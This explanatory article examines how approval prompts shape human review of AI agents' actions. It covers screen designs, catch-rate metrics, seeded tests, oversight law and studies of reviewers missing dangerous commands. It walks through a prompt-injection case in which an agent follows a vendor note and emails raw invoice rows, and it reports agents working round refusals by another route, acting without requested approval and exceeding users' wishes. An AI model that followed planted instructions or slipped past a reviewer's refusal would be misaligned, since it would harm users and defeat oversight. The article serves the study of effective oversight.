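# How interfaces shape human review of AI agents' actions under time pressure

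## What is a person shown when an AI agent asks for approval?

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. These tools let an agent run commands on a computer, edit files, send email, fill in web forms or move money. Because some of these actions are hard to undo, many agents wait for a person's approval before taking them.

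An approval prompt is the screen that stops the agent until a reviewer approves or refuses its action. The reviewer is often the person who gave the agent its task, but in a company it may be a colleague who has never seen the task. The safeguard works only if the reviewer can tell a harmful action from a harmless one in the time available, which depends heavily on what the prompt contains.

### From proposal to execution

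A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives the values (the "arguments") the tool should use. The software around the model reads the message, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which then writes its next call. A single task can take dozens of these rounds. The approval step comes after the model writes a call and before the software runs the tool, so a refusal can still prevent the action.

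OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, developer documentation for the company's coding agent Codex, describes how the agent asks for approval to run a typed command. Codex first lists the command as pending, along with the folder in which it will run. It then sends the application on the user's screen an approval request, which may include a reason. The user can accept the command, accept it for the rest of the session, decline it or cancel. Codex then runs or drops the command and reports it as completed, failed or declined. The approval request has no field for the user's original instruction or the steps that led to the command. It identifies the conversation it belongs to, so an application can look these up and display them if its developer builds that feature.

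### One request in five forms

The information on an approval screen can matter a great deal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example written for an experiment on these screens. An agent has the job of reconciling a company's supplier invoices, and its user wants an external auditor to receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions (prompt injection). It follows them, copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and asks to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains raw invoice rows when the user wanted only totals sent.

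Written out, the request could look like any of these:

| Form | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| One-line prompt | Send report.csv to the auditor? |
| Raw payload | Tool: send_email. To: external auditor. Subject: Invoice reconciliation. Attachment: report.csv. |
| Trace | 1. Opened supplier invoices. 2. Read vendor note. 3. Selected raw invoice rows. 4. Wrote report.csv. 5. Pending: send report.csv to the auditor. |
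| Decision summary | Goal: give the auditor the reconciled figures. Uncertain: whether report.csv holds more than totals. Alternatives: make a new file with totals only, or open report.csv before deciding. |
| Consequence statement | Sending report.csv would give the auditor a file that the agent built from raw invoice rows. |

The one-line prompt takes a second or two to read. It shows the reviewer the type of action and the file's destination, but not the file's contents. Even a reviewer who remembers the restriction has no particular reason to connect it with this request, especially since a file called "report" sounds like a summary.

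A raw payload is the exact command or tool call that will run, with its arguments. It lets a reviewer see mistakes that a loose description ("send the report") might hide, such as a wrong address in the recipient field. Hossain and colleagues call this kind of violation local, because it is evident from the call itself. They call a violation cumulative when a person can recognise it only by relating the call to earlier steps. The invoice request is cumulative, because every argument is what it should be and a reviewer could not find the problem by studying the payload alone. The reviewer would have seen the rows if the agent had pasted them into the body of the email, but the payload shows only the name of an attachment.

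The trace lists what the agent has done so far, in time order, and it contains the missing evidence. Line 3 reveals the problem to a reader who also has the user's instruction in mind, which is why Hossain and colleagues put the instruction on the same screen as their log. The reviewer still has to notice that line, follow the rows into report.csv, follow that file into the email, and compare the result with what the user allowed. This is easy with five lines, but Hossain and colleagues' scenarios had up to 12 steps, and a long coding session can produce a far longer record in which nearly every line is irrelevant to the pending action. A trace also shows only what the software recorded. If the software logged "wrote report.csv" but not where the contents came from, a reviewer could read every line and still miss the violation.

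A decision summary is a short account of the proposed action, its goal, what is uncertain and what else could be done. It gives the reviewer a third option besides yes and no, which here would be to ask for a new file or look inside the existing one. Its weakness is that the agent writes it. The summary in the table happens to raise the right doubt, but an agent acting on the planted instructions could just as easily write that report.csv "contains the totals requested" and that nothing is uncertain. The reviewer could not tell from the summary alone that this was false.

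A consequence statement is a single sentence on what the action would cause, given the earlier steps. It states where the file came from and where it would go, so the reviewer only has to compare it with the user's restriction, "summary totals only". The screen designed by Hossain and colleagues shows that restriction first, word for word, followed by the exact transfer, the relevant history, and the consequence statement directly above the decision buttons. The statement describes the effect and leaves the reviewer to judge whether it is a violation. Instead of relying on the agent's own account, the system uses a separate recorder to log the calls the agent actually makes and a tracker to assign each new file the combined ancestry of everything the agent read to write it.

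That last rule is deliberately cautious, so the same sentence could also appear above a proper request. A file that held only totals would still descend from raw invoice rows, because the agent has to add up the rows to get the totals. To tell the two cases apart, the reviewer has to open the events behind the sentence, which the screen highlights, and check whether the agent copied the rows or summed them.

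### Approval beforehand, and checking afterwards

All five forms assume that the agent waits. Researchers on aircraft automation call this management by consent: the machine acts only after a person agrees. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops it. The practical difference is what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the reviewer of the invoice request is at lunch, an agent that needs consent doesn't send report.csv, and the auditor waits. An agent managed by exception might announce that it will send the file in ten minutes, and the auditor would have the raw rows by the end of lunch.

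A person can also check the work once it is done. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it edits files in the project folder without asking. The user reviews the changes later, in an editor or with a tool that shows the differences between versions. Reviewing late does little harm when the user can reverse the edits, but it is too late to stop an irreversible action, such as emailing invoice rows to an auditor.

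Reviewing a tool's result after the tool has run can still prevent a later action. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes how its code editor, Visual Studio Code, separates approval to run a tool from approval to pass the tool's result to the agent, because a result may contain planted instructions. In the invoice case, the second kind of approval would let the reviewer check the vendor's note before report.csv existed. The reviewer would have to spot the instructions inside the note, which is a different task from judging an email.

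Management by consent protects the user only as far as someone pays attention to each request. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval prompts accumulate. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of any, instead of checking for oneself. Queue pressure is the urge to decide faster because other proposals are waiting.

### What current products display

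Coding agents mostly show a short description of the action along with its raw content, such as the command to be run. Anthropic's example of a prompt in Claude Code's manual mode is a request to run a program's tests. The prompt has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a common language for typed commands) and shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes, answer yes and stop further questions about commands of the same form, or answer no. Some prompts add an option to switch to automatic mode, in which a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions. Recent versions of Claude Code start in automatic mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise.

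Claude Code also lets the user attach a comment to an answer. If the user refuses an action, the agent receives the comment as the reason and carries on from there, but if the user approves it, the agent receives the comment only after the action has run, which is easy to overlook. So if a reviewer approves the invoice email and adds "totals only, please", the email is sent with the rows included before the agent receives the comment.

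In Visual Studio Code, the approval prompt shows the tool's name and input parameters, and the user can allow the call once or choose a broader permission. According to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, the general and terminal confirmations in sessions with its Copilot agent do not let the user edit those parameters, so the user must approve the call as written or skip it. Users can expand the calls in the conversation to inspect their inputs and output.

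Codex asks less often. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its usual setting lets the agent read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but the agent must ask before changing files elsewhere or using the network. For some network requests, OpenAI tells developers to show the destination and not to assume the command will be meaningful to the user. Codex also groups simultaneous requests to the same destination, so one approval can let several waiting actions proceed.

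Browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, are built for people who may never have seen a tool call, so their makers describe the screens in terms of everyday acts. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks for confirmation in the chat before it does something hard to reverse or makes a financial, legal or other commitment. Permission to visit a website does not waive this later confirmation. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* adds a review at the start, in which the user reads the agent's plan and then clicks "Start Task". During the task, Google aims to have the agent ask before it sends messages, submits forms or changes the user's data, and the agent may hand steps such as completing a payment over to the user. Approving a plan at the start would not have helped with report.csv, because the agent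 departed from its task only after reading the vendor's note. Anthropic's Chrome extension has a manual mode that pauses before each action for the user to choose "Allow" or "Deny".

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a pattern for companies that build such prompts themselves. In its Cloudscape guide *User authorized actions* (2025, revised September 2026), the dialog has a title such as "Allow npm test?", a sentence of explanation and, if the builder needs it, a collapsed section with the full parameters. The guide recommends more detail when the stakes are higher. Its sample prompt for deploying new software includes how long the switch will take (about ten minutes) and how long the user can still reverse it (24 hours). Another sample, for deleting three databases, warns that live services still depend on two of them. These details are close to consequence statements, but they concern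 the effects of the action, while a warning about report.csv would have to explain how the agent made the file.

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of them relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, had no permissions that users could set, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it. Michael and Roesner also repeatedly saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even when it was set to "Needs approval".

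Workflow tools are for organisations where the reviewer may work in another department and answer hours later. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a workflow that pauses, sends the request to a separate approval application and resumes when the reviewer answers. If nobody answers in time, the workflow can pass the request to someone else or fall back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. AWS considers it a mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. Yet the confirmation feature in its own Bedrock Agents service supplies only the function's name and parameter values for the reviewer to approve or reject, so the application's developer has to add the rest.

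## When does a review change the outcome?

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses a harmful action and the refusal stops it. In the invoice case, the reviewer would have to find out that report.csv contains raw rows, know that the user wanted only totals, and click "no", and the click would have to stop the email. If any of these steps fails, the auditor receives the rows, just as if the agent had never asked.

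### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system needs the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own decisions, and the intention to reduce risk.

The evidence has to be on the screen in a form the reviewer can use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between having the right information, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. In the invoice case, the raw payload lacks the information, a reviewer can miss it in a long trace, and a colleague who has never seen the user's instruction could misread it.

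Reading the evidence takes time and skill. Time pressure can leave a reviewer knowing too little, as Sterz and colleagues point out. In extreme cases it also leaves them unable to act, such as when a system offers an override for only a split second. Extra time won't make up for missing skill, because a person who can't read Bash commands will learn little from one however long they look at it.

Reviewers must also be able to reject an AI system's output without being penalised. Sterz and colleagues describe people who have to file a report after every override, and who may let an output through because they doubt they could justify rejecting it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also wanted reviewers to have the authority to overrule an AI system and to feel confident that nobody would penalise them for it, according to Data Protection Report's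 *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

Finally, the refusal must take effect before the harm occurs. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. With agents, a refusal can fail less obviously, because many agents continue the task after being refused. An agent that can't email report.csv to an auditor might upload it to a folder the auditor can open, in which case the reviewer would have stopped the email but not kept the data from the auditor.

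### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them harmful, and two reviewers each check all 1,000. Each approves 970, which matches the 97% approval rate in Claude Code.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 970 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |
| Harmful proposals refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless proposals refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
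| Catch rate | 100% | 0% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 98% | 97% |

Reviewer A prevents every harm, while Reviewer B prevents none and blocks more legitimate work. The approval rate doesn't show this difference because nearly all the proposals are harmless. It is informative only when harmful proposals outnumber refusals. If 50 of the 1,000 proposals had been harmful, a reviewer who refused only 30 would have missed at least 20.

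The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer refuses, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless proposals that a reviewer approves. Together with prevalence, the share of all proposals that are harmful (here 1%), they give the benefit and the cost of a review:

Harms prevented = proposals × prevalence × catch rate

Harmless work refused = proposals × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − legitimate approval rate)

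By these formulas, Reviewer A prevents 1,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10 harms and refuses 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.02, or about 20, harmless proposals. Reviewer B prevents no harms and refuses 30 harmless proposals.

The figure for harms prevented is correct only if the agent never causes the same harm another way after a refusal. If it did so in a fifth of cases, Reviewer A would prevent 8 harms instead of 10. The formula also counts all harms equally, so a reviewer who stops nine misdirected emails but lets the agent delete a customer database is counted as preventing nine harms out of ten, even though the deletion does more damage than the emails would have. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

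### Better judgement or more refusals

A reviewer can catch a larger share of harmful proposals by getting better at distinguishing them from harmless ones, or by refusing more proposals overall. Signal detection theory gives a way to tell which has happened.

The theory treats each proposal as giving the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful proposals look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the reviewer can't tell the groups apart at all. The criterion, written c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to refuse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

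d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer refuses, or one minus the legitimate approval rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes about −2.05.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the harmful proposals and refuses 2% of the harmless ones. The table shows two ways to raise this reviewer's catch rate to 80%, again assuming that 10 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful.

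| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Refuses more | 8 of 10 | 112 of 990 | 2.05 | 0.19 |
| Judges better | 8 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 2.90 | 0.61 |

A company that tracked only the catch rate would see the same improvement in both cases, although one also adds 92 refusals of harmless work. When approval screens are compared this way, a new design may look better only because it makes people warier. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two forms of AI advice can produce equally accurate decisions while shifting how much evidence people demand, and that expertise in the subject doesn't prevent this.

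Refusing more can still be the right policy. In the table, the warier reviewer prevents three more harms at the price of 92 needless refusals, which is worthwhile if a harm is more than about 31 times as bad as a needless refusal. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the general rule for where to draw the line. A reviewer should refuse when the evidence is more than β\* times as likely to come from a harmful proposal as from a harmless one, where

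β\* = (harmless share ÷ harmful share) × (stakes of judging a harmless proposal ÷ stakes of judging a harmful one)

The stakes are the value of getting a proposal right plus the cost of getting it wrong. If 1% of proposals are harmful and the stakes are the same for harmful and safe proposals, β\* is 99, so the reviewer should refuse only on very strong evidence. If the stakes are 99 times higher for harmful proposals, β\* falls to 1. Warnings also change the threshold. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) recommends that a person working with an alarm system use two thresholds, requiring less evidence to act when the alarm has sounded than when it is silent.

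### Measuring the catch rate with planted cases

All these calculations require a catch rate, which ordinary records don't contain. A company can check Reviewer B's 30 refusals in an afternoon, but to find the harms that Reviewer B missed, it would have to check the 970 approvals.

A seeded test avoids the problem by planting harmful proposals among real ones. The reviewer sees them as usual, and the software quietly blocks any that the reviewer approves. The tester knows which proposals are planted, so the share of these that the reviewer refuses estimates the catch rate. Companies can also use planted cases to keep reviewers attentive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the same method for testing how well job candidates check AI-assisted work. The candidate receives a document with a known number of unsupported statements, and the tester counts how many the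 candidate corrects and how many true statements they change by mistake. Refusing or delaying something that breaks no written rule counts as a false alarm. A candidate with doubts should instead raise them with whoever has the authority to decide, which in the invoice case would be the user.

Small tests measure a reviewer's catch rate imprecisely. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%; with 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. A perfect score also makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number caught and one to the number planted, so 10 out of 10 counts as 95%.

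Planting more cases would measure the catch rate more precisely, but it can also distort it. If the planted cases raise the share of harmful proposals from 1% to 5%, the reviewer has good reason to become more suspicious. Under the signal detection model, the reviewer who started with a catch rate of 50% would reach about 79% by adjusting perfectly to the new odds, without getting any better at telling harmful proposals from safe ones. The tester would then overestimate the reviewer's usual catch rate. Planting only one case per 1,000 proposals would largely avoid this, but collecting 100 results would take 100,000 proposals.

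Planted cases may also be too easy. A tester can quickly write a command that deletes a whole folder, while a case like report.csv requires a believable history in which every step looks normal. A reviewer might catch all of the deletions and none of the leaks. Testers should therefore use cases that resemble the harms the company fears and report results for local and cumulative violations separately.

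### What the law requires

European law sets standards for human review, but they don't cover most approval prompts. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Both laws would apply to an agent that rejects job applicants, but normally not to one that asks to run a program's tests.

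Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates this bias with the UK Post Office, where trust in a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence against the system.

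Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since a reviewer can have it and still miss the raw rows. It would also be hard to prove in court that the bias had swayed a reviewer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that this requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been, and concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. A test with planted cases could add to that evidence, because the right answer to each case is known. It would help less where people dispute the right answer, as they do over what selection rates are fair for minority groups.

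Article 14 is not yet binding as of December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July moved the start date for high-risk systems on the Act's main list of sensitive uses (Annex III) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products already under EU safety rules (Annex I) has until August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to late technical standards.

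The GDPR, by contrast, has applied since 2018. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), EU data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that a token review doesn't count as human involvement. A company can't escape the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions by having someone approve every score without looking. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that the Dutch authority had fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. Uber has appealed. The authority treated those decisions as fully automated, so the case doesn't settle how careful a review must be when a person does take part.

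The UK has gone further in defining human involvement. Since 5 February 2026, its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced the GDPR's general prohibition on solely automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". In its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the regulator (the ICO) expects a trained reviewer to consider the relevant data and to have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks still have no human involvement.

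The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has found employers falling short of meaningful human involvement. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person made them.

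The UK rules may soon become more specific about agents. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), on 13 November, it still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. It also asked companies for evidence on AI agents by 20 November to help prepare a statutory code, as Rijo reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

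None of these rules sets a minimum share of harmful proposals that reviewers must catch. A reviewer could satisfy every item in the UK's draft guidance and still miss half of them. In 2019 the ICO suggested flagging reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have assessed its outputs. Agreement alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a good reviewer of a system that errs once in 100 cases should agree with it in about 99 of them.

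### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he concludes that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect. They follow wrong outputs and overrule correct ones. Green argues that requiring human oversight can then make a flawed system look acceptable, and that it lets the vendor and the government agency avoid responsibility when the system causes harm. He also mentioned overseers' tight schedules and large caseloads to the *Financial Times* in 2025, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

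Green writes about government, but the same could happen with approval prompts. A company whose agent leaked the invoice rows could point out that the reviewer clicked "yes", even if the prompt showed only a file name.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and present empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

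Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but they cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors and others in which better design helped them. In one approach, the software offers a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise a person chooses. For some tasks, limiting people to that set made the joint decisions more accurate. Sterz and colleagues also address the problem of shifted blame, arguing that people are morally responsible only if they had the power, knowledge and self-control to act. By that standard, a reviewer who saw only a file name would not be to blame for the leak. This is a persuasive moral argument, but a company could still blame the reviewer.

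Gaube and colleagues reply that oversight needn't depend on one person watching every output. Besides real-time review, they propose that developers look for patterns across many decisions and that compliance staff enforce legal duties. Developers could then discover that an agent repeatedly attaches raw data, even if individual reviewers miss it, but this would come too late for the first auditor. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents. They share Green's worry about an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

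These replies show that oversight can work under the right conditions, but not that a particular company's reviewers meet those conditions. Green's demand for evidence beforehand therefore still applies, and it is easier to satisfy for approval prompts than for many government decisions. People may dispute for years whether a parole or welfare decision was right, but a company can plant a harmful email in a test queue and learn within minutes whether the reviewer stops it.

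## How many dangerous actions do people catch at today's approval prompts?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a seeded test in which most of the 1,053 participants approved a dangerous command. The company published it on 7 August to explain why new sessions of its coding agent would soon start in automatic mode, in which a second model reviews actions.

### One dangerous command per session

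Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor, which had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

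The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
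| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have stopped only six more commands, so 110 would still have got through instead of 116.

With this many testers, the true catch rate for similar people in the same setting is probably between 12% and 16%. The rate fell during sessions, from about 17% for commands that appeared early to about 5% for those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Those who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have been more likely to see the command late. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared.

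A catch rate of 13.6% is low but better than chance. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts, and someone who refused 3% at random would catch 3% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, d′ would be about 0.8 overall. After 50 prompts, it would be about 0.2, which is little better than guessing.

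The automated reviewer's score needs the same check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as permission. Real overreach may therefore be harder to catch than the planted commands, but with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

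### How far can the result be trusted?

The testers were working on an artificial project and had nothing to lose if a command wiped a folder, so they had less reason to read commands than a developer with a customer database on the same machine. Some may have recognised a command as dangerous and approved it anyway to finish the task, while others may never have read it. The experiment counts both as misses, and Anthropic doesn't report asking anyone why they clicked "yes".

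Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell much about individuals from the result. A catch rate of around 14% could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. A company could deal with the first situation by choosing its reviewers carefully, but in the second, every reviewer would miss most of the dangerous commands. Planting ten dangerous commands per tester, spread over several days, would show which is closer to the truth.

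Keeping the testers unaware of what the study measured makes it more realistic, because developers at work aren't warned that the next prompt might be for a dangerous action. Knowing that they were under evaluation could have made the testers more careful than usual, or reassured them that someone else had made the environment safe.

Anthropic had an interest in the study's outcome. It was about to change its default, and it says in the same post that automatic mode lets the agent work longer without interruption and that teams using it complete more work. The vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic commissioned the study and chose what to publish. The post gives no examples of the planted commands, which another team would need to repeat the test.

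The comparison is also with a typical user, and Anthropic gives careful users different advice. In March it wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to automatic mode is "arguably a regression". In August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. Neither post measures how many dangerous actions careful reviewers catch.

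Simon Willison (2026) accepts Anthropic's main conclusion in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't keep them safe, but points out that automatic mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that use planted instructions. Anthropic had reported that none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in automatic mode.

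### What users do with real prompts

Real users approve even more than the testers' results might suggest. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March, although they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but Reviewer A had the same approval rate and caught every harm. The rise from 93% could reflect a better agent or less careful users.

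The settings that users choose are more informative, because they show how many actions never reach a person:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. These are probably shares of all users, since they add up to almost 49.5%. If so, nearly everyone who writes such a rule writes a very broad one.
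- 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off.

A reviewer can't refuse an action that never produces a prompt. If real users caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, and such commands were equally common in all sessions, turning off prompts in a quarter of sessions would lower the overall catch rate to about 10%. Broad auto-approval rules would lower it further. The actual drop may be smaller, because some people turn off prompts only where the agent can't reach anything valuable.

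Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions with manual approval and in automatic mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm of at least this severity, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

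Unlike the tester experiment, this comparison uses real sessions with real consequences, but it has two weaknesses. First, it covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions those are. If its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automatic ones, and automatic mode's advantage would disappear. Second, users chose their own mode. People who work on production systems have good reason to prefer manual approval, especially as Anthropic recommends it for the riskiest changes, and their agents are also the ones that can damage those systems. So the figures show that users approve some seriously harmful actions, but not that manual approval causes more harm than automatic mode.

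### When the prompt doesn't show the damage

The planted commands were recognisably dangerous, but in practice a reviewer can read a whole command and still not know what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The reports cover 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled the causes of 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its work.

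They found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Six reports fall into both groups. So nobody reviewed the action in most of these cases, and a more attentive reviewer might have done no better in many of the others.

One of the uninformative prompts asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine way to install a program. Approving it lets the agent run whatever setup.py contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe the command `cargo build`, which builds a project from source code written partly by strangers. If one of them has hidden a malicious script in their code, the build can read the user's private login key, and the prompt will still show only `cargo build`. Willison imagines a similar attack, in which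 a software package includes instructions for the agent to "fetch the model files" before running its tests, using a program that steals data. He doubts that any version of automatic mode could prevent it.

The harm itself is usually easier to see. Users noticed it immediately in 83% of the reports that mention when they noticed. The true share is probably lower, since people can't report harm they never notice. Even quick discovery often comes too late. Of the reports that mention recovery, 40% describe a loss that the user could not fully undo.

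None of this evidence gives a catch rate. When a user refuses a dangerous command, there is no accident to report, so a collection of accidents contains the failures of review and almost none of its successes. Zhong and colleagues can show how prompts fail, but their figures would be the same whether users refused one dangerous command for every accident or a thousand.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

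People did much better in an experiment with browser agents, at least on some tasks. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into a choice they might not otherwise make. One site had a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data, and another added an extra item to the shopping cart.

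The 22 participants each completed eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI. They supervised it by watching a recording of its work. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as an objection. Tang and colleagues didn't tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

Supervisors avoided between 25% and 100% of the manipulations, depending on the design. They avoided 85% on average across the 16 designs, compared with 72% for people working alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, a tie at 100% in four, and a worse result in two.

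Much of the credit for the 85% belongs to Operator. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself. In the other five it stopped to ask the user, and these are the cases that most resemble an approval prompt:

| Design | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing wording on a consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
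| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

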